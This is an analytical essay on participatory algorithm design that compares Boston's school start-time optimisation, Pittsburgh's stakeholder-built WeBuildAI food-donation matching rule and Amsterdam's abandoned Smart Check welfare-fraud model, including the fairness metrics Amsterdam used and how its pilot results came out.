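The district began surveying parents and staff in the autumn of 2016. It asked them to rate each quarter-hour start time between 7:00 and 9:30 from 1 ("strongly dislike") to 7 ("strongly like"). Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee that governs the district, reports that 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered. More than 300 people came to 17 events. The presentation gives a total of about 20,000 people, which seems to include more than 10,000 website views.

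The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. They then averaged the scores at each school, counting parents twice as heavily as staff, and weighted the schools by enrolment. Rescaling stops generous raters from counting for more than harsh ones, but it also removes information about how much people care. For example, two parents might both like 8:00 most and 7:15 least, but one rates those times 7 and 5 while the other rates them 7 and 1. After rescaling, both parents' scores are 1 for 8:00 and 0 for 7:15.

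Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but people disagreed widely, even within one school. At one large elementary school where 76 parents answered, every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Raising the average score even slightly would also have required many more buses. The district concluded that optimising this score made little sense and turned to the four broader aims, which many people had supported at meetings.

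### The new timetable and the protests

On 6 December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a policy based on these aims. Families learned their own schools' times the next day. Chakrabarti and Bruzek (2017) reported for the Boston public radio station WBUR that 105 of the 125 schools would change their times. Some elementary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018* reported that some children would finish as early as 1:15.

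The timetable did well on the district's measures. It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 percent to 6 percent. Based on enrolment in Boston Public Schools' *BPS at a Glance* for the following year, about 11,000 teenagers would have started later. The share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would have fallen from 33 percent to 15 percent, and the district expected the plan to free as much as $18 million for classrooms.

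But the four aims left out what earlier finishes would cost parents, so a plan that saved money on buses could leave some families paying more for childcare. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, told the School Committee that she already couldn't afford after-school programmes and asked, "So, who's going to pay for it?", according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017).

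The plan also seemed to fail on one of the aims it included. WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) described the Henderson, a school with high school students and medically fragile pupils. The district had promised exceptions for such schools, but the Henderson would open much earlier, and its parents could not understand why.

More than 80 people signed up to complain at the School Committee's meeting on 13 December, and over 8,000 signed an online petition. Five city councillors asked for a delay. When Chang cancelled the plan, he wrote that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (GBH, *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times*, 2017). The MIT team described a delay during which the district could adjust the weights, but Goodman says Boston soon abandoned the start-time project.

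The district kept its new bus routes. It had already used the MIT program that autumn to take 50 buses off the road, which saved about $5 million a year and left the average ride at about 23 minutes. Two years later The 74, an education news site, found that the district was running nearly 400 fewer trips. The success of the start-time plan depended far more on whether people accepted the weights, because the plan had to make some families' days harder to improve others', whereas a new bus route can save money without changing a child's day much.

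### Did the district ask the wrong question?

One explanation for the protest is that the district asked parents about their general preferences but not about the trade-off. The Boston Education Justice Alliance, a group of parents and students, made this complaint in the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*. The group agreed that most parents at the meetings had supported later starts for teenagers, but said nobody had asked them about earlier starts for young children.

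The survey did ask parents to rate early times, so the complaint is not quite accurate. But it presented each time separately, so a parent could rate 8:00 highly for a teenager and 8:15 highly for a six-year-old without learning that the buses made it hard to provide both. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) found that few parents had thought about how high school start times affected teenagers' sleep before the district commissioned the program.

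The district had some warning that people disagreed about start times. Its November presentation included the views of parents and teachers who liked a 9:30 start, including a parent who wanted school to end late so that they could work until 5:00. Another parent argued that since every time would offend somebody, the district should take parental preference "largely off the table". The district used this disagreement as a reason to stop optimising for preferences, but it was an equally good reason to show people a draft and find out which objections were serious.

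The program took about thirty minutes to run, so drafts would have been quick to produce. Goodman thinks if families had worked with an early version, they might have chosen more stability and less equity. The Globe later published a simulation that let readers vary cost, parents' preferences and student health. Ito, then the director of MIT's Media Lab, thought such a tool would have been extremely useful from the start.

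Better questions might not have saved the plan. Ito believes that people who understood its purpose would have agreed that the new timetable was better overall, but he doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily. He compares the case with research on self-driving cars, in which people approved of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save many pedestrians but said they would never buy one. Similarly, a parent might accept earlier elementary starts in a survey and still object when their own child's school moves to 7:15. To find out whether families would object, the district would have had to show them their own schools' times, which it did only after the vote.

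The surveys and meetings count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Families could stop the plan by protesting, but they had no way to revise it. With a way to revise it, they could have asked for a penalty on large changes to start times, or on sending siblings to school at very different times. The MIT team says its formula can include such concerns, but the district withdrew the plan before anyone tried a second version.

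### Did better-off families win?

Ito first took the protesters' side. He co-signed an op-ed with the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts arguing that the city's political process, not the algorithm, was to blame for the plan. The MIT researchers then showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, though white families made up only about 15 percent of the school system. The researchers had also noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier parts of the city.

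This supports a different explanation, in which better-off families protested most and kept a timetable that served poorer children worse. Open protest can favour such families because attending a weekday evening meeting takes free time and often a babysitter. People who lose from a published timetable also know exactly what they are losing, while those who gain may hardly notice; Ito suspects that families who liked their new times paid less attention. The people a reform would help most may also not be affected yet, such as children who will reach high school in a few years.

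Boston's politics had favoured middle-class families before. *“Quality, Close to Home” and Invisible Zero-Sum Politics*, a study of the city's 2013 rules for assigning pupils to schools, found that officials invited broad participation but shaped the agenda to favour what middle-class participants wanted.

However, the photograph shows only the objectors who came to a meeting. Rodriguez spoke against the plan, as did the local NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the groups supported later starts for high schools but argued that the burden of the plan would fall disproportionately on families of colour. They worried that poorer households had less flexibility to adjust.

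The figures on who would have gained are also mixed. Poorer teenagers had much to gain, because they were especially likely to have the earliest starts. Among younger children, Chang pointed out, only 10 percent of white pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31 percent of Black pupils and 27 percent of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have started that early. The new timetable would have closed the racial gap by giving all three groups more early starts. Chang and committee members admitted there was little research on how such early starts affect young children.

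Accounts of the district's equity analysis also disagree. Goodman writes that about 54 percent of pupils in each major racial group would have had the popular slot between 8:00 and 9:00, whereas no group had a majority of its pupils there before. The parents' group QUEST claims in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* that Black, Latino, white and Asian families would all have lost places in that slot. Both claims can't be true of the same pupils, but Goodman's figure covers all ages, so QUEST may have been counting only younger children.

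The civil rights groups later argued, in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, that distributing start times equally is not enough to make a plan fair. A 7:15 start that only annoys a family able to pay for an afternoon programme may be a crisis for one that can't. The groups had also heard from high school students who worried about jobs, after-school activities and looking after younger siblings, so even some of the teenagers the plan was supposed to help had reasons to want a different version.

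The evidence shows that withdrawing the plan left many poorer teenagers with very early starts, and that the crowd at the meeting did not represent the district's families. It doesn't support the claim that privileged parents blocked a reform that poorer families wanted. The civil rights groups wanted high schools to start later without elementary schools starting so early, which would have required more buses. The expected savings of up to $18 million gave the district some room to pay for them.

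The survey could not show what poorer families wanted, because schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates. Bertsimas and colleagues say it remained unclear whether households with different incomes, and so different working hours, wanted different start times for their young children. Ito suggests having a representative sample of residents debate the goals for several days. Such a group could have included the families missing from both the survey and the protest.

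## A food-rescue charity whose stakeholders built the matching rule

In Pittsburgh, the charity 412 Food Rescue and a team of researchers let the people involved set the weights, whereas Boston's officials asked families what they wanted and then set the weights themselves. The charity takes surplus food from shops and other donors and sends it to non-profit organisations such as food pantries and shelters. When a donor calls, a dispatcher on the charity's staff picks a recipient, and a volunteer who sees the job on the charity's app drives the food there. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how donors, recipients, volunteers and staff spent a year building an algorithm to recommend recipients. The paper cites Boston's timetable as a warning about designing without the community.

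The charity wanted an algorithm because a dispatcher might have to place more than 100 donations on a busy day, and because 20 percent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 percent of the donations. Food Rescue Hero, the non-profit behind the software that 412 Food Rescue uses, explains that busy dispatchers call organisations that reliably answer the phone, so those with irregular hours miss out.

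The charity wanted short drives for its volunteers and more food for the organisations with the greatest need. These aims can conflict because donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient tends to favour richer neighbourhoods. The staff were unsure how to balance the two.

### Modelling each person's judgement

The first step was to choose the factors that the algorithm would consider. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had already studied what people involved with the charity thought was fair. From their answers, the researchers kept eight factors that came up often and had reliable data:

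- travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves
- the poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood
- the median income there
- access to fresh food there
- weeks since the recipient's last donation
- its total donations in the past three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat.

They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have hinted at the clients' race, gender or age.

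Each participant then spent an hour answering 40 to 50 questions. Each question described two invented recipients and asked which should get the donation. From the answers, a program estimated how much weight the person gave each factor:

score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a factor on a scale from 0 to 1, and each *β* is that person's weight for it. Suppose someone's weights are 0.6 for poverty and −0.4 for travel time. A recipient with 0.5 on both factors scores 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. One with 0.2 for poverty and 0.1 for travel time scores 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, so the model ranks the first slightly higher. The method allows for some randomness in people's answers, especially when two scores are this close. The researchers tried more complicated models, including neural networks, but this simple sum predicted people's answers best.

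In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, then adjusted the rules after trying them on a few new pairs. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rule that size should not matter. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions so the program could update its model of them.

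In the third session, participants could check the results. They answered 50 new questions beforehand, and a researcher then showed them graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's own answer. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the model the program had learned and five chose the rules they had written.

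The paper gives accuracy figures for 14 of them. On average, the learned models correctly predicted 83 percent of the fresh answers and the written rules 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The least accurate learned model got 56 percent. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which introduced the voting approach, had reported roughly 90 percent for the food-rescue models, which was somewhat optimistic.

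The two methods also drew different opinions from the same person. One member of the charity's staff prioritized income and poverty when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She chose the learned model because she found it more practical. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules, which predicted 76 percent of his answers, over the learned model, which predicted 90 percent, because he thought policy should follow from principles. An accuracy test can't settle which set of a person's priorities should be used to vote, so the choice of method partly shapes the objective.

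### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the available recipients. The Borda count, a voting method, then combines the rankings. If there are *m* recipients, a recipient gets *m* − 1 points from each model that ranks it first, *m* − 2 from each that ranks it second, and so on down to 0 from each that ranks it last. The recipient with the most points ranks first overall.

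Suppose three voters rank three recipients:

| Voter | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
| Recipient organisation | Youth club | Shelter | Pantry |
| Volunteer | Shelter | Pantry | Youth club |

The pantry gets 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 points, the shelter 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the youth club 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. Counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie, but the shelter wins because nobody ranked it last. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is fairly simple and robust to errors in the rankings. Moving a recipient up someone's list also never hurts that recipient. But like Boston's rescaled survey, the method discards information about how strongly people feel.

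All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Most donors also put themselves last. The participants reasoned that the staff knew the whole operation, while donors had no further part in it once the food left their doors.

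These weights can change the winner. If each voter in the example casts their group's whole share, the pantry now wins with 2 × 46 + 0 × 24 + 1 × 19 = 111 points. The shelter gets 1 × 46 + 1 × 24 + 2 × 19 = 108, and the youth club gets 48.

The real system divided each group's votes equally among its members. Each of the three staff members had about 15 of the 100 votes, each of the eight recipient representatives had 3, each of the six volunteers had about 3, and each of the six donors had about 2. The charity therefore had nearly half the votes, and its dispatcher would also make the final decision.

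The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with each one's Borda score, its average rank within each group, and the factors that made it stand out. Nearly all participants were glad that a person would decide, since a dispatcher may know things the data leave out. Seven also wanted to see each group's first choice, because the compromise list often included none of those first choices.

### The test on past donations

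Lee and colleagues ran the finished rule on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance to the recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
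| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index of inequality | 68 | 42 |

A Gini index of 0 would mean that every organisation received the same number of donations, and an index of 100 would mean that one organisation received them all. The rule spread donations more evenly and sent them to poorer areas, with slightly shorter drives. It could improve both equity and driving distance because the dispatchers had often chosen for convenience, which served neither aim especially well. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the rule would handle cases where more equity requires longer drives.

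The comparison probably makes the rule look better than it would in practice. The researchers excluded recipients that were closed or could not take the type of food, but their simulation assumed that the remaining recipients always accepted the donation. Dispatchers had to find an organisation that would answer the phone and had room that day.

The test also can't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random distributed donations more evenly than the stakeholders' rule did, with a Gini index of 32, though random choice ignores need and distance. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) developed another matching algorithm using the same charity's data and report that it also greatly improved fairness. Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) describes a matching system that researchers redesigned for Feeding America,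 a food bank network. The redesigned system sent more food to smaller food banks and reduced waste. Experts can evidently make food distribution fairer, so the argument for WeBuildAI depends more on whether the people affected should decide how much fairness to trade for efficiency.

### What participants said about fairness and trust

All the participants said the charity's openness and the inclusion of several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust. One volunteer called it "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Eight people came to see the charity more favourably, four of them because they had learned how hard the decisions were.

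A volunteer in her twenties trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had built it together. But she had worked hard on her own model and could not tell whether others had taken the same care.

These interviews are weak evidence about anyone outside the project. The participants had answered an email from the charity, and those interviewed at the end had stayed for months, so they were probably well disposed towards it. Their interviewers had also built the system. A school dining manager said he thought the algorithm was fair partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers, but most people affected by an algorithm will never meet its designers.

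The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but they learned, and could check against the models, that some volunteers gave recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member said that "you end up hearing from the people who care". The staff also discovered that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations.

The groups agreed on a good deal, which made the task easier. All had distance among their top three factors and favoured organisations in greater need, so they differed mainly over how to balance these priorities. Lee and colleagues say they still need to test the method on a community with polarised opinions, which might also need open debate.

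### Missing people and ageing models

The clients who eat the food had no models of their own, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The researchers reasoned that clients usually don't know how their food reaches the pantry, and the charity lacked their contact details for privacy reasons. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit clients and more people from minority groups in later work.

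The process also took a lot of time. Participants who finished it attended at least four sessions of an hour or more, answered scores of questions between sessions, and earned $10 an hour. Of the 23 who began (counting a couple who took part together as one), eight dropped out early, usually because their schedules or jobs had changed.

Those eight people, including four of the six donors, never reached the checking session, but their models stayed in the vote. The models predicted about 82 percent of their owners' answers, but a model can predict well and still contain a rule its owner would reject. Four of the people who did check their models preferred the rules they had written, partly for this reason.

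*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of participatory projects, objects to treating a model of someone's preferences as equivalent to the preferences. The model records what the person thought at one time, but opinions change and people join or leave the community. The Pittsburgh participants had already revised their views between sessions. Lee and colleagues considered an open system in which people could join or update their models at any time. This would bring the process closer to a participatory loop, but it would require repeatedly asking people for their time.

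They were less worried about cheating. They thought it virtually impossible for participants to benefit from false answers, because the same model votes on many unpredictable donations. That argument is persuasive against a plan to win one particular delivery, but a large pantry could improve its chances across all deliveries by claiming that large organisations deserve priority. With about 3 votes in 100, it would gain little on its own, though several large pantries could gain more if they did the same.

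### What the charity's software uses now

The 2019 paper ends with a plan to put the system into use. *The Right to AI* (2025), which surveys nine participatory projects, still lists the outcome as a prototype. The undated *Current Projects* page of Lee's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin says the team is working with an international food-rescue organisation and exploring how to extend the method to other places.

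Food Rescue Hero's research with Lee and her colleague Jonathan Lynn did lead to a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which it describes in *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*. The tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are near the donor or haven't received a donation for a while. The dispatcher still decides who gets the food. The description doesn't mention voting models. Food Rescue Hero asked dispatch teams for feedback after the launch, but doesn't mention asking volunteers or clients.

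Two factors move a recipient up this ranking, distance and time since the last donation, and 412 Food Rescue's staff had weighted these most heavily in 2019. The ranking omits poverty, income and food access, which the dissatisfied volunteer cared about. Food Rescue Hero says this is because food insecurity isn't measured consistently across the areas its partners serve. However, the 2019 models used poverty rates and a federal measure of food access, so its American partners may have a partial substitute.

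Lee and colleagues distinguish direct participation, where people's models become part of the final rule, from mediated participation, where designers listen and then write the rule themselves. Suggested Nonprofits is mediated participation at most, and the stakeholders had no power to make the charity adopt their version.

The simpler tool may still have helped. In *People over algorithms*, Ridge reports that the organisations in the lowest quarter for deliveries have doubled their deliveries since the launch. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and gives no comparison group. Some of the rise may have happened anyway, since unusually low counts tend to move back towards the average.

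412 Food Rescue has also adopted an ordinary optimisation system for a different task, alerting volunteers to new jobs. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* found that it made rescues more efficient. Lee and colleagues accept that designers can work without participation when everyone agrees on the measure, such as when the only goal is to shorten drives. Finding a willing driver is closer to that kind of problem than deciding who gets the food.

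### Asking people about the objective itself

WeBuildAI replaces the designer's formula with a vote among models. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) later proposed a much smaller change. In the standard way of dividing goods, people report how much they value each item and the designer maximises the total value. Shirali and colleagues would also ask people which aims they care about. The designer would then replace each person's value with one that reflects their chosen aims, while keeping the same goods, limits and method of adding up value across people.

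Their main example is a dislike of inequality:

*v* = *u* − *αD* − *βA*

Here *u* is what a person's own share is worth to them. *D* is how far others are ahead of them, and *A* is how far others are behind, each averaged over all the other people. Each person reports *α* and *β*, which measure how much the two kinds of gap bother them.

Suppose a pantry values a delivery at 45, a shelter values it at 36, and the delivery can be divided. The standard method gives it all to the pantry, for a total of 45. If *α* and *β* are 0.2 for both, the gap of 45 lowers the pantry's adjusted value to 45 − 9 = 36 and the shelter's to 0 − 9 = −9, for a total of 27. The new method instead gives four-ninths to the pantry and five-ninths to the shelter, because each then gets a value of 20, which leaves no gap and a total of 40.

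Shirali and colleagues define the loss as the fall in the original total, here 45 − 40 = 5, and the gain as the rise in the adjusted total, here 40 − 27 = 13. They prove that the loss, as a share of the original total, grows at most in proportion to how much people dislike inequality, however many people take part. In some cases the gain is many times larger than the loss. But one person can bear most of the burden. Here the pantry's share falls from 45 to 20. In the worst case with *n* people, someone's value can drop to nearly 1/*n* of what it was.

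These results are mathematical and were not tested on people. The new method maximises the same total that is used to measure its gain, so the gain can never be negative, and a positive gain is no evidence that the participants would be happier. The designer still chooses the list of possible aims. Few people could say whether their *α* is 0.2 or 0.3. Shirali and colleagues suggest estimating such numbers from partial rankings, but that would bring back some of the questioning that took the Pittsburgh participants many hours.

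## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the council of benefit recipients

In Pittsburgh, the people who ate the rescued food had no say in the rule for distributing it. Amsterdam did consult people on benefits about Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model the city began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop. The city went ahead and tested the model on real applicants in 2023, then abandoned it that November because it could not rule out discrimination.

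MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, and their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the reporters several versions of the model. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

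### What Smart Check did

Until 2007 the city visited every welfare applicant at home. Later, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit them unannounced. An investigation can delay money the applicant badly needs. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

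Dutch officials already had a poor record of using software to detect benefit fraud. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

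The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. One internal document projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 factors, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid factors that might stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, an algorithm that lets staff see how each factor affected the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and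 a third would make the final decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned to predict investigators' conclusions. Those conclusions are a proxy for whether an application deserved investigation, and the city admitted that its staff had labeled cases subjectively. If staff had misjudged one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn the same mistake. The past cases were also unusual because investigators had found more than half of them worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

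### The council's advice to stop

City staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after work on it began. The ordinance that set up the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), gave it up to 15 seats. At least a third were for people on benefits who spoke for themselves, and the rest were for organisations that represented them. The council could advise the city's executive on welfare policy whether or not it was asked, and the executive had to take the advice into account, but the council had no veto. Arnstein would have called this placation, the highest rung of tokenism on her ladder.

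Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council wanted to know whether the system would help or hurt her. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they formally advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, lists their reasons. They considered it discriminatory to treat factors such as year of birth as signs of fraud. They objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also thought it was disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

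When fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate model can flag more honest people than fraudsters. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud. A model that catches 24 of them and wrongly flags only 5 percent of everyone else will still flag about 49 honest people, about twice the number of fraudsters it catches. However, Smart Check was meant to find serious errors as well as fraud, so the share of applications it should have flagged may have been higher than 3 percent. Caseworkers were also already screening every application, and they too flagged many honest people. The argument is therefore stronger against intensive screening in general than against replacing caseworkers' screening with a model's.

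The developers cut the number of factors, removed age, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. But they treated the council's advice as comments on the design, even though its main recommendation was to have no such system. The council could get the model revised but had no way to block it, whereas families in Boston could only block the timetable.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. He may be right, but if no redesign could have won them over, they were in effect saying that the city should not build it.

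Elected politicians heard about the project even later. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said she and her colleagues learned of it in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. She felt they were being informed rather than asked to vote.

### Four ways to measure wrongful flags

The developers were mainly asking whether the model treated different groups equally. The answer depends on how one counts mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

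| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | everyone flagged ÷ whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | people wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

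Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth, because flags on them were more likely to be mistaken.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that every group should bear this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

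This is a reasonable choice, but an honest applicant might prefer the false positive rate, which gives the chance that someone who has done nothing wrong will come under suspicion. The two measures can't both be equal if one group contains more people who need investigating. If *s* is a group's false positive share and *p* is the proportion who need investigating, then:

false positive rate = *s* ÷ (1 − *p*)

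The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for the others. If the city had brought *s* to 15 percent in both groups, an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 28 percent chance of being flagged, and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 37 percent chance. When *p* differs between groups, the only way to equalise both measures is to flag nobody wrongly. Because *p* is based on the judgement of city staff, part of the difference in *p* may reflect their bias.

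### Correcting the first model

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the data did not prevent either result, because other factors can be correlated with them.

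Next, the team changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. The team gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the opposite cases.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 50 of 100 Western applicants in the training data had needed investigation. Counting each of the 60 as 0.92 of a case and each of the 50 as 1.1 cases makes both totals about 55. Similar adjustments bring the total for applicants who had not needed investigation to 45 in each group. The weighted data then contain no overall link between nationality and the need for investigation, though the model can still learn one within smaller groups.

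Reweighting nearly equalized the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but other gaps remained or grew. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly suspected. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. These results fit fairly well with Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another, though the claim is too strong as a general rule because a better model can sometimes improve several measures together.

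Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that a model that treats migrants fairly on average might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. As more characteristics are combined, the number of groups grows quickly and each contains fewer people, so bias becomes harder to detect.

### The pilot in 2023

In internal tests before the pilot, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, and the city claimed in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation.

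The journalists found that the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at identifying applications that should be flagged. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children were also at greater risk, which the city had not checked for in its own analysis.

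The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. It had learned from cases in which more than half the people needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the cut-off would have been an easy fix, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam says the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether a human reviewed the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article says one did, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the first screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's, so any claim about which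 was more accurate is less secure.

The two accounts of bias may be easier to reconcile. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. If the rate for women was 22 percent higher, the model wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. So the journalists could have found a real difference in the pilot's results, and the city could still have been unable to tell whether the model would discriminate in future.

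Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He had required certainty that the model would not cause unintended discrimination, which the team could not provide. Some team members wanted another year to improve the model. De Zwart had advised the city earlier that month to end the project, partly because he thought the evidence that it was useful was too weak to justify the risk. The elected council endorsed the decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

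### Measuring a system and refusing it

The best argument for the city's approach is that its tests also exposed bias in the human process. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, a very different pattern from the discrimination against migrants in the childcare scandal. Ending Smart Check left the flagging to those caseworkers again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to the old process was itself a decision, because that process has biases too. The city promised a report on those biases, but by mid-2025 it had postponed it several times.

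Measurement also revealed that the reweighting had failed. The reweighted model met the city's chosen standard almost exactly, and only the pilot showed that this result did not hold for new applicants. The Participation Council had warned that the computer might discriminate, but it had no way to show which groups would be worse off.

Van der Vliet was not surprised that the existing checks were biased, and said the council had always thought so. Her reply also points to a weakness in the city's defence, because the city could have counted the caseworkers' mistakes without building a model to replace them. It could have stopped in March 2022 and continued to study human bias without exposing applicants to the pilot.

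The fairness tests also left the system's aim of finding suspicious applications unchanged. They concerned how wrongful suspicion was distributed among applicants. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in a recipient's life, and officials' distrust. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That system might use some of the same data, but people on benefits would have much less reason to fear it.

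Other organisations also disagree about whether a fair version is possible. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, so a lower false positive share might satisfy it. Amnesty International opposes the use of AI for such decisions altogether, whatever the test results. The subtitle of its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling a smokescreen for structural discrimination.

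Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the project's development. The council certainly influenced which data the model used. The evidence that it ended the project is weaker, because the city continued for 20 months after the council's advice and stopped when the model failed a test that officials had set. Groot Wassink had made continuing the project conditional on passing that test, but not on the council's consent.

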